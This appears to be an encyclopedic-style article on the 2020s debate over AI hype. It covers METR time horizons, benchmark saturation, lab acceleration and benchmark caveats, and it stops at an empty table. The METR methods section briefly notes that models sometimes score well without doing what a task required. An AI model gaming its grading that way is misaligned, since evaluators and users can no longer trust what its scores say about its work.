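# Is AI overhyped? The 2020s debate over AI capability and the lag in public perception

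## What do people mean when they say AI is overhyped?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things that otherwise take human thought. Since about 2020, most of the public argument over AI has concerned language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions and write prose and computer code. The best known is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. The companies that make these models promise a great deal, and investors have paid for data centres on a vast scale. Many people, including some experts, reply that AI is overhyped.

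On Saturday 24 October 2026, two writers published verdicts that sound like opposites. Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed eighteen months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and concluded that nearly everybody had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, found "zero financial payoff" for American companies outside the technology sector in Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*. *Apollo analysis shows no one besides the biggest tech giants is seeing* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Slok's charts show revenue per worker at seven technology giants rising from $550,000 in 2022 to almost $800,000, while at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 share index it has stayed at about $550,000 since 2019.

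Todd and Slok can both be right, because Todd looked mainly at what the models can do and how quickly they became able to do it, while Slok looked mainly at what the companies that buy AI have earned from it. Todd accepts much of Slok's point, writing that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far.

### Five claims under one word

To call something overhyped is to compare it with what somebody said or expected of it. The charge therefore needs a target (whose expectation?) and a date, and people often leave out both. They use the word for at least five different claims:

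- Current systems are weak: they can do little of value, whatever the demonstrations suggest.
- Progress is slow or ending: next year's systems will not do much more than this year's.
- Systems are too unreliable to use: they manage hard tasks, but not dependably enough for work that matters.
- Investors will not earn back the money they have put in.
- Companies exaggerate what their products do or soon will do.

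Each meaning of "overhyped" calls for different evidence. Unreliability, for example, often shows only in daily use. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recalls that for most of 2025 he did not rely on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, because he had to correct it so often that it did not clearly save him time. He was an interested and expert user throughout, and his complaint was about the tool's dependability. He no longer had that complaint after a new model came out in November.

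The claim about money can be true even if the technology is excellent. If ten companies each build enough data centres to serve the whole market, most of them will lose money however good their models are. Wells Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, cites a Bank of America survey from November 2026 in which a record net 38% of fund managers said companies are overinvesting in AI. Stringham, who helps mid-sized firms adopt AI, does not conclude that AI is worthless, and the survey question does not imply it.

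As for exaggeration, Rebecca Coyne (2026), in *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, warns public bodies that many companies' claims about their current products are really claims about future ones. The warning is useful, but Coyne's examples of failure come from software that scores people for hiring, lending or criminal justice, which is a different technology from a chatbot. Because the word "AI" covers both, it is easy to apply a judgment about one to the other. Rodney Brooks (2025), in *AI Perception vs. Reality*, recounts how the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare the situation to a language whose only noun for bicycles, container ships and nuclear submarines is "vehicle".

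Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, partly agrees that AI is overhyped. At a dinner with reporters in August 2025, according to Fortune (2025), he agreed that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI and called some start-up valuations "insane", but also called AI the most important thing to happen in a very long time. As the head of an AI company, he has an obvious interest in the last opinion and a less obvious one in the others. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, took nearly the opposite view in an interview that October, reported by Timothy B. Lee in the newsletter Understanding AI. Karpathy thought the need to raise funds had led AI leaders to make unrealistic promises, and that much work remained before AI could act dependably on its own. Yet he expected the world to find a use for all the data centres under construction.

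Some critics of hype make none of the five claims. Ben Green (2026) argues in *Deconstructing AI Hype* that hype does harm by concentrating power and resources in the AI industry, whether or not what the industry says is accurate. No test of a model could support or refute that argument.

### The basic terms

A language model starts as a program that predicts the next word in a text. Its makers run vast amounts of writing through it and repeatedly adjust it to improve its predictions. Nobody gives it a dictionary or a grammar, but by the end it has formed its own way of representing what words mean, as Robert Wright explains in a book excerpt in Fortune (2026).

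Frontier models are the most capable models that exist at a given time, whether or not the public can use them. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos but did not release it, saying its ability to find and exploit security flaws made it too dangerous.

A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. According to Willison (2025), OpenAI started this line of development in September 2024 with a model called o1. Developers train such models largely on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests.

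Developers call a model an agent when it uses tools, such as a computer terminal or a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents for programming.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. People in this debate often mention FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems.

The free tier is the version of a product that a company offers without payment, usually with weaker models or tighter limits. The gap between the free and paid versions can be large. In December 2024, the same week that Platformer published *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* by the technology journalist Casey Newton, OpenAI put its most powerful reasoning model behind a $200-a-month subscription. Two people who had both "tried ChatGPT" that week might therefore have used quite different models.

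### Earlier booms, and the years since 2020

AI's history gave people good reason to discount the new claims. Since the field got its name at a workshop in 1956, it has, as Brooks describes, gone through repeated rounds of enthusiasm followed by "AI winters", when funding dried up for all of AI or for parts of it such as robotics. The historian Thomas Haigh blames the winter of the late 1980s on the fallout from a bubble of hype. In *The AI Illusion* (2026), Roberto Pieraccini, a veteran of speech recognition, recalls that in the 1990s he and many colleagues believed natural spoken conversation with machines was a few years away, and that they kept saying so every year for decades. Bill Gates's predictions of when speech recognition would become mainstream ranged from 2002 to 2015. More recently, social scientists took forecasts of self-driving trucks seriously enough to study what other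 jobs displaced drivers might do, but the trucks did not arrive on schedule. These failed predictions are a weaker reason to think a promised technology will never arrive, since machines did learn to converse, nearly thirty years late and through a completely different technology.

Attempts to say where the current boom stands on the usual curve have not gone well. The consultancy Gartner draws a "hype cycle" in which a technology climbs to a peak of inflated expectations, falls into a trough of disillusionment and then rises to steady usefulness. Gartner judged in November 2024 that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, had just passed its peak. Fourteen months later Coyne placed AI near the peak. A survey of AI researchers that accompanies Brooks's chapter has a different weakness: 79% of those who answered denied that the current perception of AI matches reality, but only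 about a third of the participants chose to answer that part, and the question did not ask in which direction perception errs. (Brooks takes the answers as a complaint about hype, which is probably what most respondents meant.)

The main dates of the present debate are these:

- 2020: OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that wrote fluent text on request, and the psychologist Gary Marcus made fun of its absurd solutions to everyday problems.
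- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let ordinary people try a language model for themselves.
- March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4, and within days hundreds of experts called for a pause of at least six months in the development of more powerful systems, as CTech's *AI plateau?* recounts.
- September 2024: OpenAI released o1 and so began the run of reasoning models.
- August 2025: OpenAI released GPT-5 to a disappointed reception, and Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming".
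- November 2025: Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.1, and with them coding agents became "reliable enough to use on a day-to-day basis", in the judgement of Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*.
- Early 2026: Programmers who had experimented with these agents over the holidays began to use them for their actual work.
- June 2026: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that refuses security work, and the US government took it off the market within days, until 1 July.
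- Autumn 2026: AI models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September, as Todd reports, while in October and November Slok and a record share of fund managers doubted the returns on AI spending.

People still disagree about how big an advance GPT-5 was when OpenAI released it in August 2025. OpenAI had delayed the model repeatedly, and expectations had grown for more than two years, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. Cal Newport, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, found it marginally better than its predecessors at some things and worse at others, and noted that more than 4,000 users signed a petition within days to get an older model back. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5*, replied that the jump from GPT-4 was big, and looked small only because OpenAI had already released o1 and its successor o3 in between. So people could see the release as a stall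 or a large advance, depending on which model they had used last. In programming, at least, AI did get much better within four months.

### Who the sceptics and enthusiasts are

In a December 2024 essay in Platformer, written after attending the Curve, a Berkeley conference for people who build, study and regulate AI, Newton divided AI's critics into two camps. Critics outside the industry, who post on social networks and write newsletters, tend to think AI "is fake and sucks". Those who work on AI or research it tend to think it is "real and dangerous", and Newton sided with them. By "real" Newton meant a genuine innovation that will probably sustain a large and profitable industry. As evidence, Newton cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the quarter of a trillion dollars that technology companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025, and a file of surprising uses, such as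 reproducing the lost voice of a patient with the nerve disease ALS.

This combines several of the five claims. Newton's definition of "real" already includes profit, so a person who thinks the models are superb but the business is hopeless fits neither camp. The beliefs Newton attributes to the "fake and sucks" camp also combine separate claims: that language models cannot lead to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), that making them bigger brings diminishing returns, that these limits are permanent, and that Silicon Valley will probably never recoup its investment. None of these is a claim that present systems are fake. The planned spending is also weak evidence against people who think the spending is a mistake.

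In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, Benjamin Riley (2024), who writes about AI in education, sorted the sceptics into groups and asked whether the members of each think AI is fake or that it sucks. His answer for the cognitive scientists, including Melanie Mitchell and François Chollet, was no. They doubt that larger language models alone will reach human-level intelligence, but many are fairly optimistic about other routes. Linguists who doubt that the models understand language use them in their own research. Teachers who worry about AI worry because it works well enough for students to let it do their thinking.

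Willison (2024) counted at least nine groups in Riley's scheme and found his own name in one of them, the "Technical AI Skeptics", which he thought sounded right. Yet in November 2026 he wrote that he did not expect to go back to typing most of his code by hand. If someone can be fairly labelled a sceptic and also be an enthusiastic daily user, such labels are a poor guide to what people think AI can do.

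Other replies support the same conclusion. David Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, accepted that AI is real but called the hype manufactured. Marcus, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, objected that Newton had never engaged deeply with his arguments about the limits of language models. He added that Satya Nadella and Sundar Pichai, who run Microsoft and Google, had recently come to similar conclusions. Newton had conceded that Marcus does not quite say AI is fake. Still, Riley chose the examples, mostly scholars and professional writers, so they cannot show that the cruder view is rare on social networks, where Newton said he had encountered it.

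Lee went to the same conference a year later and divided the debate differently. In Understanding AI in October 2025, he described people at one end who expect human-level AI soon, followed by an extreme acceleration of science and economic growth, and people at the other who consider AI practically useless. Lee thinks both are wrong because neither allows for the years that companies need to reorganise their work around a new technology. Factories, for example, took about four decades to make full use of the electric motor. On this view, AI is already impressive, the industry will probably be profitable in the long run, and the economy will change slowly.

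Slok's flat lines a year later are roughly what one would expect from Lee's account, but someone who thinks AI is useless would expect them too, so they don't show which view is right. Lee's middle position did not prevent him from underestimating the pace of the technology itself. He quoted with approval Karpathy's remark that the industry faced a "decade of agents", not the single year its leaders had described. The next month, companies released the models that made coding agents dependable enough for Willison's daily work. Programming is only one occupation, though, and an unusual one, since a computer can check so much of the work.

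## How fast have measured AI capabilities changed?

Researchers have measured AI's progress most carefully in programming, because a computer can check so much of the work. The best-known measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models. In March 2025, METR researchers proposed describing a model by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan et al., 2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizons of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, the best models had a horizon of about a working week.

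### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure a task's length, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete it as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which limits the effect of one very slow worker. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate. The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, whereas debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault, can be a single long task.

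METR then gives the model a set of tools and runs it six times on every task. A program scores the results. Staff look for runs in which the model scored well without doing what the task required, and rescore them.

Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. To summarise the pattern, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the probability of success to the logarithm of the task's length. It is easiest to write with odds, the ratio of successes to failures:

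ln(p / (1 − p)) = −b × log₂(t / h)

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds at a task that takes a human expert time t, and h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The log-odds of success fall by b each time the task length doubles.

If a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and b is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, its odds of success double each time the task length halves. The odds are 1 to 1 at 4 hours, 2 to 1 (67%) at 2 hours, and 4 to 1 (80%) at 1 hour, so the model's 80% horizon is 1 hour. A 99% success rate requires odds of 99 to 1, which the model would reach only on tasks under two and a half minutes long. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

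Real models have similar curves. When GPT-5 came out, it had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The first horizon is about five and a half times the second, compared with four times in the example, so GPT-5's success rate fell a little more gently as tasks got longer.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times have no background in the task, so they are comparable to a new hire or a freelancer, who takes longer than someone who knows the project.

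### From minutes to a working week

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated many of the horizons. The figures below come from that revision, except those for Claude Opus 4.6, which come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
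| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The newest figures come from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026 with tasks far longer than the old ones. Relaying a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

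Doubling times are easier to compare as growth per year. If a horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

and in a year it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d). Doubling every 7 months gives 2^1.71, or about 3.3 times a year. Doubling every 4 months gives 2³, or 8 times. The difference compounds quickly: after two years a one-hour horizon would be about 11 hours at the slower rate and 64 hours at the faster one.

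METR's January revision gave a different doubling time for each starting date. The doubling time was 196 days from 2019, which METR rounds to seven months although it is nearer six and a half. It was 131 days from 2023, equivalent to growth of about 7 times a year, and 89 days from 2024, equivalent to about 17 times a year. The latest doubling time is 3.6 months, or growth of about 10 times a year. That is slower than the pace METR measured from 2024 on, but about three times the yearly growth in the original headline figure.

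### How firm the numbers are

The growth rate is better established than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the timings as large as the spread between individual workers would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error that multiplies every task's time by the same factor changes every horizon by that factor, so the doubling time stays the same. A proportional error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For instance, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the long tasks look shorter than they should, and the newest models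 have done better than METR's chart suggests. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

The longest time-horizon estimates had become especially unreliable by early 2026. METR's January set included 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them. The best models also succeeded at nearly every task, leaving few failures from which to estimate their limits. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated, and in May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% in the January revision, although the model had not changed.

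METR's curve uses a logarithmic scale, which assumes that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is as big a step for an AI as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs steadily, which makes the first step much easier. Models crossed this easy stretch during the fast growth METR found from 2024. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached an hour by the following February. Some of that growth therefore probably came from tasks that were barely harder for an AI, though on Fithian's evidence the later climb from one hour to a working week did not.

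A single release can mislead even more. On 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon on METR's chart was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) records that METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May at 3 hours 6 minutes. The record had more than doubled in 18 days, and a year at that rate would multiply it by more than two million. But the dates partly reflect METR's timetable. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April, METR needs at least a week or two to test a model, and it had not yet published results for some other recent models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A longer comparison gives a believable rate. The horizon rose from 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 186 minutes for Mythos Preview in May 2026. That is nearly three doublings in nine months, or about one every three months, although METR changed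 its tasks in between.

### Benchmarks that filled up

Scores on fixed benchmarks have risen just as abruptly. The best score on FrontierMath went from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to Todd. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark.

The ARC-AGI tests, which François Chollet began, use puzzles that people find manageable to test whether a solver can work out an unfamiliar rule. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids changing and must infer how to change a new one. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, as Chollet and colleagues reported in the paper *ARC-AGI-2*. Eighteen months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to an ARC Prize Foundation result that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

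By then the foundation had released a harder test, ARC-AGI-3, which puts the solver in small interactive worlds. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, reports that at the test's launch in March 2026 people could solve all of these worlds and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% on the standard test setup and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

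The test setup matters in that comparison. The previous OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). OpenAI's announcement led with the higher number. Both scores can be valid, but measuring progress between models requires scores from the same setup.

Percentages also distort the pace, because a score can only move between 0 and 100. Todd admits having missed in early 2025 that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Odds measure the pace better. The odds of a correct answer rose about 24-fold on FrontierMath in nine months and more than 700-fold on ARC-AGI-2 in eighteen, and both come to roughly one doubling every two months. This estimate is rough because each series has only two points, and these benchmarks are famous partly because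 scores on them rose so fast. Still, it suggests that the leap from 40% to 94% did not require a sudden burst of progress. If a model improves steadily, its score on a hard test will stay low for a long time, rise quickly through the middle and then level off near 100%.

### One scale for many tests

A saturated benchmark can no longer rank the best models, and a new one has no past results for comparison. The research group Epoch AI addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI uses all the available scores to jointly estimate a capability level for each model and a difficulty level for each benchmark. Models that have taken both an old test and a new one make it possible to compare results across the two.

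GPT-6 Astra ranked first on the index with 166 points, two more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol, Epoch's Jaeho Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The points have no natural unit such as hours, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. A single score also hides how uneven a model's abilities are. Astra scored 170 when Lee counted only mathematics benchmarks and 164 when he counted only software engineering benchmarks, where Fable 5.1 led with 167. The index is also only as broad as the tests it includes. Neither of the models that led it in November met Epoch's standard for an employee when Hong (2026) tried them on Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

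### Problems nobody had solved

Unlike benchmark questions, open problems in mathematics have no known answers, so a model cannot have learned a solution from its training text, and nobody can have tuned the test to suit the model.

In September 2026 an OpenAI model seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each in 2000. Todd writes that formally validating the result could take several years, and that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In November a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, which concerns the pattern of the prime numbers and had been open since 1859.

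These results are better evidence than the rise in FrontierMath scores that AI can now do original mathematics. Todd had expected a wide gap between answering difficult questions with known answers and having new ideas, but in mathematics the gap turned out to be narrow. The results are worse evidence of how fast AI is improving, because OpenAI and others announce the problems their models solve and seldom the ones they fail at, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate or track it over time. Mathematics also suits these models unusually well, because a proof is either valid or not and a computer can often check it, which isn't true of a historian's or a manager's work.

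### Has progress sped up?

There is good evidence that progress sped up once, in about 2024. Whether it has sped up again since then is much less certain.

Epoch AI looked for changes in the pace of progress on four measures of capability, including its own index. It found a clear acceleration that seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Epoch warns that the acceleration may not be general, because most of the benchmarks with a long enough history cover programming and mathematics. In these fields a computer can check whether a model has succeeded, so developers can train the model by reinforcement learning, which means letting it practise and rewarding success.

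METR's November update partly supports the warning. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used OpenAI's figures on its own staff's use of AI to argue that time horizons on such work are far shorter than METR's trend implies, and grew much more slowly between June and October.

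The case for a second acceleration comes mainly from Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the central estimate to 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's tentative guess that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

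Outsiders can do little to check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) offers a simpler explanation than AI speeding up its own development. Responding to METR's assessment, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* splits Epoch's index by company and attributes the 2024 acceleration to OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no change of pace that year but a similar acceleration, also about a doubling, in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, when it began using reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale, and Anthropic did so later. That would help explain why METR's estimate shrank to 1.4 when it included other companies, since OpenAI's faster pace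 was already part of the earlier period. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. But nostalgebraist's argument concerns when the change began, and AI could still be doing more of the development work a year later.

OpenAI's own data show a sharper acceleration. Pretraining loss measures a language model's errors in predicting the next word, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

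A sevenfold change in this number does not mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI was catching up. It had struggled for two years to scale up this first stage of training, and then, in about March 2026, a model known as Spud put two years of research to use at once. gw considers this the best explanation so far but does not claim to have proved it.

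Loss and ability also don't always change together. Jared Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes there that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. So loss hardly reflected the large advance that came with reasoning models. In 2026, by contrast, loss broke sharply from its trend, while Epoch's index and a similar one called MCI did not. METR researchers suggested in December that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The two indices are the better guide to what models can do, and they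 show no sign of a sevenfold jump.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not accelerated significantly. AI wrote most of its production code, but its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November and reported by The News International, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

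Kavukcuoglu's remark and the October report could both be true. AI could supply a growing share of the improvement while the total rate stays the same, if other sources of improvement are shrinking or getting more expensive. Still, the index is a measurement and deserves more weight than the opinion of an executive whose company sells AI models, until DeepMind publishes a newer index.

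## Do test scores show what AI can do in real use?

METR's time horizons and Epoch's index are both based on test scores, and for most people a score is useful only if it predicts how well a model will work for them. Critics of benchmarks have five main worries. Models may have seen the questions during training, companies choose which results to publish, testers can tune the setup to the test, test tasks are tidier than real work, and an average can hide unreliability. All five worries have some merit, but the last two matter most to someone deciding whether to use AI for a job.

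### Leaked questions

Benchmark questions and answers often end up on the internet and then in the text that models are trained on, a problem researchers call contamination. A model that has trained on the answers can score well without being able to solve new problems of the same kind.

Testers usually guard against leaks by keeping the questions secret. The ARC Prize Foundation reports the best scores only on question sets it has not published, according to its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). But testing a commercial model means sending the questions to the company's computers, so they are no longer fully secret. The foundation's annual competition is less exposed to leaks because the winning programs can run offline. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams scored above 85% on the private version of ARC-AGI-2 in that year's contest. The winner reached 91.25%,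 compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Leaked questions are unlikely to explain that rise, which makes them less likely to explain the similar rise among commercial models.

Even when a test is secret, a developer can train a model on thousands of similar puzzles. The model then gains a real skill, but its score may be a poor guide to how well it does tasks it wasn't trained on.

### Results that companies choose

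When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, it reported that the model beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. OpenAI also noted that Fable's result excluded nine tasks where a fallback model was used, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) called OpenAI's charts "somewhat selected" and thought the most extreme one showed Fable at its most expensive setting for no good reason.

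Independent testers rank the models differently. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz reports that the leading models tied when Fable was run one setting lower. So OpenAI's choice of charts affected which company seemed to be a few points ahead. It cannot explain the progress of the past two years, because outside testers measured that too. Artificial Analysis found that Astra scored five points higher than the version OpenAI released in September.

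Missing results are harder to interpret. EconoTimes noted that OpenAI reported no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of paid professional work. The score may have been disappointing, or OpenAI may have thought the test was out of date, but outsiders can't tell which.

### How much the setup matters

ARC-AGI-3 shows most clearly how much a test setup can change a score. The solver plays small games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses old material when the record gets long. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one.

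The two setups came out of a dispute between OpenAI and ARC Prize. In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at these games. The model scored 7.8% on the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, and reported the result in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize replied that scores are comparable only if every company's model runs without special settings. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways, and now publishes both kinds of score.

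ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. On the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7%, even with extended reasoning switched off. In the games it solved on both setups, it used about half as much text on the adapted one. On the standard setup, much of its effort apparently went into redoing reasoning it had already done.

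OpenAI's own products include features like these, so the adapted score is the better guide to what the products can do. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% overstates the progress, because the two scores come from different setups. But The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, understates the model's improvement. (A harness is a test setup, and AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can learn whatever a person can.) On the standard setup alone, the score of OpenAI's best model rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September.

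ARC Prize also tried a third setup, in which Astra could run its own code. Astra wrote small programs for each game, including a maze solver and one that predicted where guards would walk. The foundation treats those results as the joint performance of a model and its tools, since the people it tested did not even have scratch paper.

### Humanity's First Exam

A model with an average score of 97% might make rare random mistakes, or it might always fail at certain things. The average also doesn't show how often the model would get a whole series of tasks right. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, set out to measure this with 544 questions that are easy for people. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

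The questions come in 136 families of four. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote one question for each family and made close variants of it by changing details such as names or layout. They kept a question only if at least one model in a panel had failed it. Four people then tried each original question using only pen and paper, and the researchers dropped the family if more than one of them got it wrong.

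They gave each question to 18 models six times. Their strictest measure is the chance that a model answers correctly on four tries at each of the four questions in a family, 16 tries in all. If a model got c of its six tries at a question right, the chance that four tries picked at random from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. Six correct tries give 100%, but five give only 5/15, or 33%. The researchers multiply the four results in each family and average over the families.

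The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 86% on the strict measure. The table's last column gives the single-try score raised to the power of 16, which is what the strict score would be if every try carried the same independent risk of error.

| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 tries correct | All 16, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
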